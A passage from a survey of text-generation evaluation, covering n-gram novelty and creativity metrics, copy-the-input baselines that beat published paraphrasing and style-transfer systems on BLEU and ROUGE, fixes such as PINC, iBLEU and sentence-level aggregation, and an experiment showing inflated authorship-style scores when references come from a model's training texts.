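| Study | Compared with | Larger models | Post-trained models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merrill and colleagues | Training data, exact wording | Less novel | Not tested |
| Lu and colleagues | The web, exact wording | No consistent trend | Less novel |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Training data, exact wording | More novel for OLMo's poetry, otherwise little change | More novel |
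| *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* | Training data, meaning | Less novel for SmolLM2 | More novel |

Both studies that compared post-trained models with training data found more novelty, which supports the idea that the corpus matters. But the semantic search covered only the pretraining data, so anything a post-trained SmolLM model repeated from its instruction data would have counted as new.

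The comparison between model sizes is also imperfect. The researchers scored only correct answers on their maths and factual tests, so that nonsense wouldn't count as novel. The smaller SmolLM2 base model solved 40 of the maths problems and the larger one solved 394, so the two scores cover different problems, which probably also differ in difficulty.

One of their examples suggests that the filter for correctness was loose. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model answered that it is not harmful, with a calibrated score of 4.88. The post-trained model warned that gum can block the digestive system, with a score of 0.51. The researchers treat both answers as correct, although the test's reference answer is that the gum will pass through. Some of the novelty gained in post-training may therefore be error. It is also odd that the base model's answer, a plain statement anyone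 could have written, scored almost five times the human median, so individual scores for short answers deserve little weight.

### Novel wording and creative writing

Psychologists usually require a creative work to be appropriate as well as new, but the Creativity Index measures only novelty. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge both qualities. The researchers took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker* and had two open models, OLMo 7B and OLMo-2 32B, write 25 passages each from summaries of the originals. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 wrote five passages each.

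The writers made 8,618 judgments of 2,783 short expressions. Each time, they said whether the expression made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context, and whether it was unusual or original. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria.

To measure n-gram novelty, the researchers estimated how predictable each word was from the models' training data. For each word, their program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in that data and checks how often the word follows it. If the run occurs 100 times and the word follows it five times, the probability is 0.05. The researchers used an expression's perplexity under these probabilities as its novelty score.

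An increase of one standard deviation in the novelty score was associated with nearly double the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. However, in the most novel quarter of expressions, about 91% of judgments were not "creative", and 79% of the distinct expressions were not called creative by any writer. The score also missed creative expressions made of ordinary words. About 25% of the creative expressions had below-average novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which one writer praised for conveying emotional distance.

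The 91% is not as bad as it sounds. The writers called only 7% of all the expressions novel, so even a useful score would select mostly uncreative ones. They also seem to have agreed very little on which ones were novel, which limits how closely any automatic measure can match their judgments. Their agreement score was 0.78 out of 1, but writers who each picked 7% of the expressions at random would score about 0.74.

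More worryingly, some expressions made sense alone but not in context, and in the models' writing this was linked to n-gram novelty. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty was associated with about 16% lower odds that an expression fitted its context for OLMo, and 38% lower odds for OLMo-2. In human writing, novelty had no effect on fit. One of OLMo-2's more novel phrases was "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust", which a writer marked down for mixing metaphors. Rewarding these models for unseen n-grams would probably produce more phrases like it.

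GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed the same tendency, but with only ten passages it was not statistically significant. The odds that a writer would call one of their expressions creative were about half those for a human expression, similar to the odds for the OLMo models.

### Comparisons of creativity metrics

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether automatic metrics can distinguish creative texts from uncreative ones in three fields. Its version of the Creativity Index averages L-uniqueness instead of summing it, so scores run from 0 to 1.

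| Texts compared | Creative set | Uncreative set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story plots (human, model-written) | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Solutions to practical problems (unconventional, conventional) | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Research papers (accepted, rejected) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The index separated creative from uncreative texts only for the story plots, where the researchers had labelled all the human texts creative and all the model-written texts uncreative. It may have detected who wrote the plots rather than how creative they were. The difference between two sets could also double depending on whether the researchers used L = 5 to 7 or L = 5 to 11.

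Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had people rate 100 human stories from an online writing forum and 100 stories from five recent models. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with the creativity ratings, and at most 0.11 with the ratings of any of ten related qualities, such as originality and surprise.

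Saakyan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the index did predict which of two passages expert writers preferred. Each pair contained two imitations of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by a model. Both findings can be true if the index mainly distinguishes skilled human prose from model prose. It would then predict readers' judgments when the experts prefer the human text, but not when readers rate both kinds about equally creative, as they did in the study by Tutone and colleagues.

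Model judges are an unreliable replacement. In the same expert comparisons, GPT-5's count of novel expressions predicted preferences slightly better than the index did. But the judge that Tutone and colleagues used gave every model-written story full marks for creativity, while human readers gave them an average of 3.27 out of 5. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports a similar bias for research questions. Judges rated model-written questions as highly novel and strongly favoured them over questions from real papers, while experts in the field preferred the real ones because they were broader and less obvious. The judges came much closer to the experts when asked how narrow each question was.

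*GENIE* (2026) also uses more specific questions, scoring the features of a text instead of its wording. For a story, one question might be how the conflict ends. The method compares the answers with those for a specified set of other responses, so an unusual ending counts as novel however the author phrases it. In tests on creative writing, changing the features affected the scores, but paraphrasing hardly did. The method requires much more computation than an n-gram search, and its developers have not tested it extensively on other kinds of text.

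### When the training data are secret

The developers of the most widely used models do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to search a substitute. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google ordinary writing tasks and measured how much of each response consisted of passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the web text. They did not count text the model could have taken from the prompt.

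Between 7% and 15% of the text, depending on the model, was in runs that matched text on the web. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing. Most matches were short, and only about 2.5% of responses contained a match of 100 characters or more. In the worst cases, nearly the whole response was already on the web, often in pieces spread across several pages.

For the human baseline, the researchers used stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training ended. The typical human text had no 50-character match, but film reviews averaged more than 7% overlap because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older reviews from the same site and 21 copied other websites. A human baseline therefore needs its own check for copying, and the median is safer than the mean.

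These figures are a lower bound on the text that also appears in the models' training data, since the substitute lacks newer and private material. A match shows that the words existed earlier, but not that the model memorised them. Many of the 50-character runs were stock phrases that two people could write independently. To estimate how much of the overlap came from memorisation, Aerni and colleagues asked the models for news articles about events before and after the end of each model's training. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Part of that gap may arise because the substitute, web text from before March 2022, also lacks reports of the later events.

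Rankings of models are less reliable, because the substitute corpus may cover one developer's data better than another's. Lu, Sclar and colleagues did not score GPT-4 against RedPajama because it ended two years before GPT-4's training data did, which would have inflated the model's score. They instead used a corpus of outputs from three open models, against which human novels scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4's text. But a corpus written entirely by models puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage, so the result shows that GPT-4 writes like other models but is weak evidence of how much it reuses from its training data.

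Comparing a model with itself avoids much of this problem, because the gaps in the substitute data stay the same. Aerni and colleagues repeated some of the tasks with an instruction not to reproduce existing text. The average overlap fell from around 16% to around 6% for the Llama models and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. A few responses still contained copied runs of 600 to 700 characters.

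## Copying the input and scores based on word overlap

Copying raises many quality scores, and the effect is clearest in rewriting tasks. A paraphrasing system has to express the meaning of a sentence in other words, while a style-transfer system has to keep the meaning but change the style, for example from informal to formal. Evaluators usually compare the output with a human-written reference, using BLEU, ROUGE-L or another word-overlap score.

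People often keep most of the words when they rewrite a sentence. Suppose the input is "How can I learn to play the guitar quickly?" and the reference is "How can I learn to play the guitar fast?" A system that returns the input unchanged gets a ROUGE-L of 0.89, because eight of the nine words match the reference in the same order. "What is the quickest way to learn guitar?" is a more useful paraphrase but scores 0.24.

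### Copies against the best published systems

In *Polly Want a Cracker*, Mao and Lee (2019) scored each input as if it were a system's output and compared the scores with the best published results. They used three datasets: pairs of equivalent questions from Quora, tweets that link to the same web page, and MSCOCO, which has several captions for each photograph. METEOR, one of their metrics, resembles BLEU but also gives credit for matching word stems and synonyms.

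| Dataset | BLEU, copy | BLEU, best system | METEOR, copy | METEOR, best system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quora questions | 41.6 | 43.5 | 38.6 | 33.6 |
| Tweets | 65.3 | 45.7 | 41.7 | 20.2 |
| Photo captions | 19.0 | 44.0 | 23.9 | 34.7 |

Copying the input easily beat the trained systems on tweets, and would still have beaten them on BLEU with the first 42% of each tweet deleted. On Quora, it won on METEOR and narrowly lost on BLEU. It did badly on the captions because people describing the same photograph often mention different things.

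Earlier papers did not list the sentences they tested on, so Mao and Lee scored all the Quora questions and tweets, which makes the comparison approximate. They also drew 1,200 random test sets from Quora, and the BLEU score for copying the input stayed between 40.0 and 43.1. The high scores could mean that the published systems were themselves mostly copying, or that the metrics are unsuitable for paraphrasing. The earlier papers included too few example outputs to determine which explanation is correct.

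Copying the input also scores well in style transfer. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019) examines systems that turn positive Yelp reviews into negative ones and vice versa. With 1,000 human rewrites as references, the unchanged reviews had a BLEU score of 31.4, while the best system's outputs had 22.5. A person can reverse "The food was great" by changing one word, so the original closely matches the rewrite even though it means the opposite. A sentiment classifier assigned the required sentiment to only 2.4% of the unchanged reviews, compared with 84.3% of the best system's outputs.

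The score for copying the input also helps to interpret the scores of real systems. Carlson, Riddell and Rockmore (2018), in *Evaluating prose style transfer with the Bible*, trained systems to rewrite one English translation of the Bible in the style of another. Their best system for turning the King James Version into the American Standard Version had a BLEU of 71.2, but the unedited King James Version already scores 68.7. For turning Young's Literal Translation into the Bible in Basic English, the best system scored 24.9, and Young's unedited text scores 9.4. The system with the lower score therefore improved on copying by about 15 points, compared with about 2 for the other. These differences are rough because the copies were scored on the full text and the systems on only four books.

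### A dataset with varied wording

A copy of the input scores much lower when the references differ more from the inputs. Niu, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models*, included a copy baseline on two datasets. On Quora questions, the copy scored 30.4 BLEU, and the best trained system, from an earlier paper, scored 25.0. On a test set from ParaNMT, a collection of paraphrases made by machine translation, the copy scored 18.4 and the best system scored 32.8. One system scored lower than the copy on ParaNMT, and it had trained only on Quora questions.

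The ParaNMT test set includes only references whose sentence structure differs from the input's, which puts copying at a disadvantage. The systems also had an advantage in scoring because each produced ten candidates and only the one closest to the reference counted, while copying produced just one.

Varied references lower the score for copying, but a copy still gets credit for every word that the input and the reference share. On ParaNMT, copying the input scored 49.2 ROUGE-L, not far below the 54.5 of Niu and colleagues' system.

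### Averages that hide copying

Evaluators of style transfer often measure accuracy (the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the target style), similarity in meaning to a reference, and fluency. A copy of the input does well on similarity and fluency but usually fails on accuracy, so combining the three scores should expose it. However, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) found in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* that this depends on the order of the calculation.

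One fake system copies some inputs and answers the rest with random sentences in the target style. Suppose it receives two inputs, copies the first and answers the second with a random sentence. The copy scores 0 for accuracy, 1 for similarity and 1 for fluency, while the random sentence scores 1, 0 and 1. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and their geometric mean is 0.63, although both outputs are useless.

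This is corpus-level aggregation, which averages each score over all the outputs before combining them. Sentence-level aggregation multiplies the three scores for each output first and then averages the products:

J = (1/N) × Σ accuracy(x) × similarity(x) × fluency(x)

Here N is the number of outputs, and accuracy and fluency are 0 or 1 for each output x. Both outputs in the example have a product of 0, so J is 0. The table shows results on a scale of 0 to 100 for a dataset of formal and informal sentences. UNMT and DLSM are earlier systems, and Krishna and colleagues developed STRAP.

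| System | Accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Geometric mean of averages | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Copies and random sentences | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |

The mixture slightly outscores UNMT and DLSM on the geometric mean, but its J is less than half of theirs. The pure copy does badly on both combined scores. It would have ranked first on BLEU alone, scoring 41.8 against the references while STRAP scored 28.8. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 earlier style-transfer papers and found that only three reported an absolute score with sentence-level aggregation.

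Real systems can also start copying their input. Krishna and colleagues trained STRAP's paraphrasing model on sentence pairs filtered for low word overlap. When they trained it without this filter, STRAP copied more of its input. Its similarity rose from 72.5 to 79.5, and its accuracy fell from 67.7 to 61.2.

Sentence-level aggregation can still be manipulated. In *Style Transfer for Texts*, Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019) replaced each output that a classifier had placed in the wrong style with a copy of the correctly styled output that shared the most wording with the input. Measured accuracy rose to 100%, and BLEU against human rewrites also rose. Such replacements cannot lower J, because the original outputs had an accuracy of 0 and contributed nothing to it. Counting duplicate outputs would reveal the manipulation.

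### Scores that penalise copying

Another repair is to compare the output with the input as well as with the reference. PINC, which Chen and Dolan introduced in *Collecting Highly Parallel Data for Paraphrase Evaluation* (2011), measures how much of the output's wording is new:

PINC = (1/N) × Σ (1 − shared n-grams / n-grams in the output)

The sum runs over n from 1 to N, usually 4, and the shared n-grams are those in the output that also occur in the input. An exact copy scores 0. In the guitar example, changing "quickly" to "fast" gives a PINC of 0.14, and "What is the quickest way to learn guitar?" gives 0.88. An unrelated sentence with no words from the input would score 1, so evaluators need to report PINC together with a measure of meaning. Carlson and colleagues reported it alongside BLEU. Their system with a BLEU of 71.2 had a PINC of only 17 out of 100, which means it left most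 of the King James text unchanged.

iBLEU combines the two comparisons in a single score. It comes from Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, and subtracts a penalty for overlap with the input:

iBLEU = α × BLEU(output, references) − (1 − α) × BLEU(output, input)

The weight α determines whether copying the input scores higher than paraphrasing it. Suppose a copy has a BLEU of 30 against the references and 100 against the input, while a true paraphrase has 25 and 40.

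| Weight α | Copy | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 24 − 20 = 4 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| 0.95 | 28.5 − 5 = 23.5 | 23.75 − 2 = 21.75 |

The paraphrase wins at 0.8 and the copy wins at 0.95. They are equal when α is about 0.92.

The choice of weight also affects how real systems rank against copying. Hosking and Lapata (2021), in *Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing*, used a weight of 0.7. On Quora questions, copying the input gave the highest BLEU of any system tested, 32.6, but the lowest iBLEU, −7.2. Their own system had a BLEU of 14.7 with the references and 14.8 with the input, which gave it the highest iBLEU, 5.8. At a weight of 0.9, the copy would have scored higher than their system, 19.3 to 11.7. Evaluators should therefore report the weight and check that the copy scores below the systems being tested at that weight.

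BERT-iBLEU, which Niu and colleagues proposed, does not need a reference. It combines B, the BERTScore between the input and the output, with S, the BLEU between them. BERTScore uses embeddings, so it can recognise the same meaning in different words. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean of B and 1 − S, with both on a scale of 0 to 1:

BERT-iBLEU = (β + 1) / (β/B + 1/(1 − S))

Niu and colleagues set β to 4, which gives meaning (B) four times the weight of new wording (1 − S). A copy has a perfect B of 1, but its 1 − S is 0, so the harmonic mean is 0. Changing "quickly" to "fast" in the guitar question gives an S of 0.86, and if B is 0.98, the score is 0.45. A freer paraphrase with a B of 0.9 and an S of 0.4 scores 0.82.

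### Agreement with human rankings

To test these metrics, Niu and colleagues showed annotators two paraphrases of the same sentence and asked which was better overall. They then counted how often each metric matched the annotators' choice, using only the cases in which both annotators gave the same answer.

| Metric | Agreement with annotators |
| --- | --- |
| BERT-iBLEU | 68.9% |
| BLEU | 45.3% |
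| iBLEU | 39.4% |
| ROUGE-L | 21.4% |

BLEU and iBLEU agreed with the annotators less than half the time, which would be worse than chance if there were no ties. But annotators could declare a tie, which may have lowered the figures.

The test also favoured BERT-iBLEU in one respect. Annotators were told to treat an identical copy as a bad paraphrase and, other things being equal, to prefer wording that differed more from the original. BERT-iBLEU also rewards different wording, so the result does not show what readers would prefer without those instructions.

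The iBLEU figure also needs caution because the score that Niu and colleagues report for the copy on Quora does not fit the formula. They give it 24.3, the highest of any system, but their numbers imply a weight of 0.9, at which the copy should score 0.9 × 30.4 − 0.1 × 100, or 17.4. They appear to have subtracted the same 3 points from every system, instead of a penalty based on each system's overlap with the input. It is unclear whether this also affected the 39.4%.

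BLEU's failure is evident even without that calculation, and relying on the metric could have led Niu and colleagues to choose the wrong model. An early version of their system scored 21.2 BLEU on Quora, while the final version scored 14.1. Yet annotators preferred the final version to a competing system that scored 22.3, choosing it in 40.75% of comparisons and the competitor in 31%.

### Current metrics

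Some recent work still includes a copy baseline. *SMCLM* (2025), a study of paraphrasing, reports these results on Quora questions, among others. The first three columns compare outputs with the references, and the fourth compares the sentence embeddings of the outputs with those of the inputs.

| System | BLEU (up to 3-grams) | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Embedding similarity to input | BERT-iBLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
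| Copy | 36.5 | 55.4 | 88.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Translation into another language and back | 22.8 | 45.5 | 85.5 | 93.5 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2 | 28.8 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 86.2 |
| GPT-2, trained for paraphrasing | 9.7 | 34.2 | 82.7 | 75.5 | 87.7 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L still rank the copy far above GPT-4o-mini, a much more capable system. BERTScore also ranks the copy higher, so replacing word overlap with embeddings does not solve the problem. A copy keeps all of the input's meaning, so a metric that measures only meaning does not penalise it.

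BERT-iBLEU correctly gives the copy a score of 0, but it ranks GPT-2 slightly above GPT-4o-mini even though GPT-2's outputs appear to stray further from the meaning of the input. BERTScore differs little between the two systems, so GPT-2 ranks higher because it changes the wording more. When *SMCLM* replaces BERTScore with sentence embeddings in the same formula, GPT-4o-mini scores higher, at 87.4 to 86.1.

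Text simplification has similar problems. *Improving Text Style Transfer using Masked Diffusion Language Models with Inference-time Scaling* (2025) describes two common metrics, SARI and LENS. SARI compares the output with the input and the references, and rewards adding, deleting and keeping the right words. LENS is a trained model that scores fluency, simplicity and how well the output keeps the meaning.

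*Simplify-This* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with prompted models. The fine-tuned models generally scored higher on SARI, while the prompted models sometimes scored higher on LENS. But many of the prompts with high LENS scores had an "identical ratio" above 0.5, meaning the models had largely copied their input. This suggests that LENS does not penalise copying enough, though only scoring a pure copy would show how much credit LENS gives for copying.

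Systems that rewrite more thoroughly can score lower as a result. The models in *German4All* (2025) had the best SARI scores on four German datasets but did worse on BLEU and BERTScore. When the researchers read the low-scoring examples, they often found good simplifications paired with poor references.

### Running the copy baseline first

Before using any quality metric to compare systems, evaluators should run it on a baseline that simply copies the input. This takes almost no extra work, because the baseline needs no model and the evaluator already has the texts.

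If an unchanged copy of the input beats real systems on a metric, a higher score on that metric is not evidence of better rewriting. The evaluator can still use the metric to check whether outputs keep the meaning, but needs a separate measure of how much they differ from the input. Publishing the copy's score beside the others also lets readers see how much each system improves on the unchanged input.

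A metric should give the copy a low score, but this test alone is not enough. The evaluator should also try copies with one word changed, unrelated sentences in the right style, and a mixture of copies and unrelated sentences, since a metric that gives exact copies low scores can still give one of these a high score.

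## Style scores when the reference is a text the system was given

A system that imitates a particular person can raise its style score by copying that person's texts, much as a paraphrasing system can raise its score by copying its input. Evaluators rarely have the text the person would have written about the new content, so they use an authorship verifier or a style embedding to compare the output with other texts by that person. If those reference texts are the examples the system was given, it can get the highest possible style score by returning one of them.

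### Three published protocols

Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer*, rewrote one Reddit user's posts in the style of another, using only 16 posts by each. Their method, STYLL, prompts a language model to paraphrase the posts in a neutral style and list adjectives that describe the target user's writing. It then gives the model each neutral paraphrase of the target's posts with the original, as examples of how to rewrite a paraphrase of the source user's post.

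They scored the results with UAR, an embedding that represents the authorship of a set of posts. Their Towards score measures how far the rewritten posts moved towards the target's style:

Towards = (S(output, target) − S(source, target)) / (1 − S(source, target))

S is a similarity from 0 to 1, and negative results count as 0. If the source and target users' posts have a similarity of 0.6, and the rewritten posts have a similarity of 0.7 to the target user's posts, Towards is (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.25. A second score, Away, measures movement away from the source user's style, and Sim measures how much of the meaning remains. The overall score is Joint = √(√(Away × Towards) × Sim).

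The target posts in these formulas are the same 16 posts in STYLL's prompt. Patel and colleagues included a baseline that returns a copy of a target post. It scored 1.00 on both Away and Towards, while STYLL never exceeded 0.16 on Towards. The baseline's Sim was 0.00, so its Joint score was also 0.

A system that only copies target posts gets a low Sim score, but one that mixes source and target posts can still score well, as it did on the corpus-level averages in style transfer. Suppose a system leaves eight source posts unchanged and replaces the other eight with target posts. Each score is computed over all 16 posts together, so if the mixture's embedding lies halfway between the two users' embeddings, Away, Towards and Sim are each about 0.5. Joint is then also about 0.5, above STYLL's best result of 0.40.

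In *TinyStyler*, Horvitz, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained a small model that receives the source text and the average style embedding of the target author's 16 posts. One version generates five candidates and uses the same style embedding to pick the best. They scored the outputs with a different embedding, UAR, because using one embedding for both selection and scoring could inflate the results.

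*AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from ten adapters, small sets of extra weights that each steer a language model towards one well-known author's style. For a new author, the system learns how strongly to apply the most relevant adapters at each layer of the model. Reinforcement learning rewards rewrites that keep the meaning and score well on the Towards metric when compared with 16 sentences by the new author.

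The evaluation reuses those 16 sentences. Thillainathan and colleagues repeated it with a style embedding and a meaning score that were not used in training, and AuthorMix had the best joint score both times. With the second style embedding, however, neutral paraphrases written without any knowledge of the target author scored 0.21 on Towards, almost as high as the 0.23 that GPT-5.1 scored with all 16 examples.

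| System | Use of the 16 examples | Style scorer in the evaluation | References |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STYLL | Shown in the prompt | UAR, not used by the system | The same 16 |
| TinyStyler | Averaged into one style embedding | UAR, not used by the system | The same 16 |
| AuthorMix | Used to reward outputs in training | The training scorer, then a different one | The same 16 |

A held-out scorer stops a system from raising its score through the quirks of one embedding, but it cannot show whether the output resembles the author's writing in general or just those 16 texts. If several of the 16 texts are shouted dialogue, a system fitted to them may add exclamation marks everywhere, and any good scorer will give its output a high score for matching them. Comparing the output with a held-out reference, made up of other texts by the author, would reveal the mistake.

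### The SeenRef experiment

In November 2026, Jung and An measured how much the choice of reference matters. They took one comment by each of 294 users from the discussion pages of Korean Wikipedia and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 list each comment's content in neutral bullet points. For each user, they trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on up to eight of the user's other comments and their bullet points. The adapted model then reconstructed the first comment from its bullet points.

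The adapter never trained on that comment, so Jung and An could compare the imitation with the user's real wording. As controls, they gave the same bullets to another user's adapter, the untuned model, and the untuned model with eight of the original user's comments in its prompt. They repeated the experiment with 160 English Wikipedia users and six comments from each.

Their Korean verifier ranks a same-author pair above a different-author pair about 83% of the time, compared with 73% for the best of twelve simpler or public methods. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 92%, but the comments may have been in its training data. For English, they trained a similar verifier and used LUAR, the embedding that the STYLL and TinyStyler studies call UAR. Another verifier, LambdaG, compares a text with a model of the author's grammar.

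The inflation index compares how far an output falls short of the author's original under two kinds of reference:

Inflation = [s_t(output) − s_t(original)] − [s_h(output) − s_h(original)]

Here s_t is the score against a text the adapter trained on, and s_h is the score against held-out texts by the same user. On the Korean verifier, the adapter's outputs scored 0.32 below the originals when compared with a training text, and 0.70 below them when compared with the average of up to four held-out texts. The index is −0.32 − (−0.70), or +0.38. Subtracting the original's score corrects for references that are easier to match, which would raise the scores of outputs and originals alike.

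| Verifier | Output minus original, training texts | Output minus original, held-out texts | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean verifier | −0.32 | −0.70 | +0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Korean | −0.122 | −0.226 | +0.104 |
| LambdaG, Korean | +6.10 | −3.13 | +9.23 |
| English verifier | −0.146 | −0.234 | +0.087 |
| LUAR, English | +0.0223 | +0.0035 | +0.0189 |

Each verifier has its own scale, so the sizes of the differences are comparable only within a row. Small discrepancies come from rounding. Jung and An advise using only the signs and rankings of the Korean verifier's differences, because its scale is uncalibrated.

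On LUAR, the adapter scored higher than the author when the references were the adapter's own training texts, but the two were statistically indistinguishable when the references were held-out texts. The extra score therefore came from closeness to eight particular training texts. If it had come from very typical outputs, a possibility that also arises in the tests for copying, the adapter would have beaten the author on held-out texts too. On the Korean verifier, another user's adapter and the untuned model gained less than half as much as the user's own adapter when the reference was training text.

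Language models acting as judges showed the same bias. Three Claude models saw three texts by a user and chose which of two outputs better matched them. They chose the output of the user's own adapter over that of another user's adapter in 75.4% of judgments when the texts had been used to train the user's adapter, and in 63.4% when the texts were held out. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the rate fell from 85.9% to 70.7%. For Gemini 4 Argon, it fell from 77.2% to 73.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

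### Memorisation is not the main explanation

The obvious explanation is that the adapters had memorised their training texts. To measure this, Jung and An gave each adapter the bullets of a text it had trained on and counted how often its output repeated at least 100 consecutive characters of that text. They then varied the training.

| Training | Memorised | Inflation (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
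| Default, until the training texts are nearly learned | 95.5% | +0.38 (0.25 to 0.53) |
| Two passes through the texts | 1.7% | +0.38 (0.23 to 0.53) |
| Three passes, much smaller adapter | 2.7% | +0.41 (0.27 to 0.55) |
| Stopped at the lowest error on held-out texts | 0.9% | +0.09 (−0.05 to 0.24) |
| Default, with 32 texts instead of eight | 96.2% | +0.13 (−0.05 to 0.31) |

Adapters that almost never memorised showed as much inflation as those that nearly always did. Adapters trained on 32 texts memorised them without measurable inflation. The intervals are wide, so inflation could still differ somewhat between the first two settings, and the 32-text adapters could have moderate inflation.

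The outputs for new bullets also contained little copied text. Only one shared a run of 40 characters with its training reference. Jung and An then masked every run of eight characters that a text shared with its reference and scored the masked texts again. The inflation fell from 0.52 to 0.43, so exact shared strings accounted for only about a sixth of it. (These figures are higher than 0.38 because this test used one held-out text per user instead of an average.)

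The training texts were no closer in topic to the originals than the held-out texts were. Looser similarity of wording explains a little more of the inflation. Inflation averaged 0.19 for the quarter of outputs least similar to the training reference and 0.68 for the most similar quarter, but the overall correlation between similarity and inflation was only 0.20.

The adapters may have learned accidental features of their eight texts, such as opening with a greeting, along with the user's lasting habits. This would explain how scores could be inflated without memorisation, and why using 32 texts seems to reduce the inflation, since accidental features matter less in a larger sample. But Jung and An did not test this explanation, and only about half of the Korean users had enough comments for the 32-text experiment.

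### Where the effect did not appear

Systems that only see the examples may be much less affected. Jung and An found no detectable inflation for the prompted model or TinyStyler on the two English verifiers. But TinyStyler's inflation was clearly above zero, at 0.025, on the style embedding it receives as input. The precaution Horvitz and colleagues took therefore seems worthwhile, and evaluators need a held-out scorer as well as held-out references.

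Jung and An also reran AuthorMix on a smaller scale. They scored its outputs against the 16 sentences it was fitted to and against 16 sentences from another book by the same author. The inflation was no greater than for the base model, with a difference of −0.0008 across ten authors. This is weak evidence about the published system, because the rerun trained each adapter for 300 steps instead of 5,000 and replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler search. Thillainathan and colleagues had found that this kind of search leaves most of the layer weights near zero, so the rerun may barely have adapted to the 16 sentences.

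Jung and An designed a task for people to rate the outputs but did not run it, so it is unclear whether readers would notice what the verifiers respond to. Such ratings would be hard to interpret anyway, because untrained raters in the AuthorMix study barely agreed about style (agreement score 0.11), and their ratings did not correlate significantly with Towards. When Patel and colleagues asked people which of two users had written a real post, participants were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 84% for UAR.

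### Remedies and their costs

Stopping training early appears to remove the inflation, but it makes the imitation worse. When Jung and An stopped each adapter at its lowest error on two held-out texts, usually after a single pass, 32.6% of its outputs were empty, cut off or highly repetitive, compared with 6.8% for the default adapters. The early-stopped outputs were also further from the originals than the untuned model's outputs. Combining early stopping with a lower learning rate reduced the inflation to 0.21 for one adapter size and 0.14 for a larger one, and only the second was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

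The author's original text can also serve as the reference, when it exists. But the Korean verifier scored the adapter's output about as close to the original as the original was to itself, so its scores did not distinguish the imitation from the real comment. With this reference, the score seems to depend mainly on shared wording. Jung and An replaced the later part of each original with text from another user's adapter, and the score fell as they kept less of the original.

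A system can score well on character overlap with the original just by repeating the bullet points, which contain 30.6% of the original's words. On chrF, which counts shared short runs of characters, the bullets alone scored 27.91 and the adapter's outputs scored 27.87. Jung and An therefore removed the bullets' words from both the output and the original before scoring. The user's own adapter then beat the untuned model by 2.4 points and another user's adapter by 1.3. On unmodified chrF, the untuned model had beaten the user's own adapter by 1.5 points.

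Jung and An's procedure, SeenRef, scores each output against several held-out texts and reports the difference between the average and the output's score against a training text. One held-out text is not enough. With a single text, the Korean adapters scored 0.83 below the originals, compared with 0.70 when averaging over up to four. On 174 new users, the shortfall with a single text was only 0.18, which could have been due to chance.

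Setting texts aside leaves the system with fewer examples to learn from. A person with 16 texts who sets aside four can give the system only 12. Choosing the four at random is best, as in the tests for copying.

Held-out texts can also help choose between outputs. Jung and An trained seven adapters per user with different settings and discarded outputs that left out content from the bullets or copied a training text. They then picked the remaining output with the highest style score against the held-out texts. The chosen outputs were 0.88 points closer to the originals than the default adapter's on chrF without the bullets' words, and 1.58 points closer on unmodified chrF. Without the two filters, the highest-scoring outputs were 2.68 points further away on unmodified chrF, so a style score alone is a poor way to choose outputs, even when its references are held out.

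This selection gives the chosen output an advantage on the held-out texts, so a final score needs fresh references. Jung and An used the original comments, which played no part in the selection.

### Reporting style beside overlap

Where held-out references are scarce, evaluators can at least report how much an output overlaps with the training texts. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports this overlap for models that imitate 30 published book authors. The method first trains an adapter on plain statements of the books' content, to find patterns in the model's internal state that carry content. It then suppresses those patterns while training a second adapter on the authors' passages, so that the model learns more about style and less about particular stories.

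Their style score is the share of outputs that six classifiers attribute to the intended author. They also report BLEU against that author's training passages, where a high value suggests copying, and a rating by two model judges of how well the output follows a requested plot. All scores run from 0 to 100.

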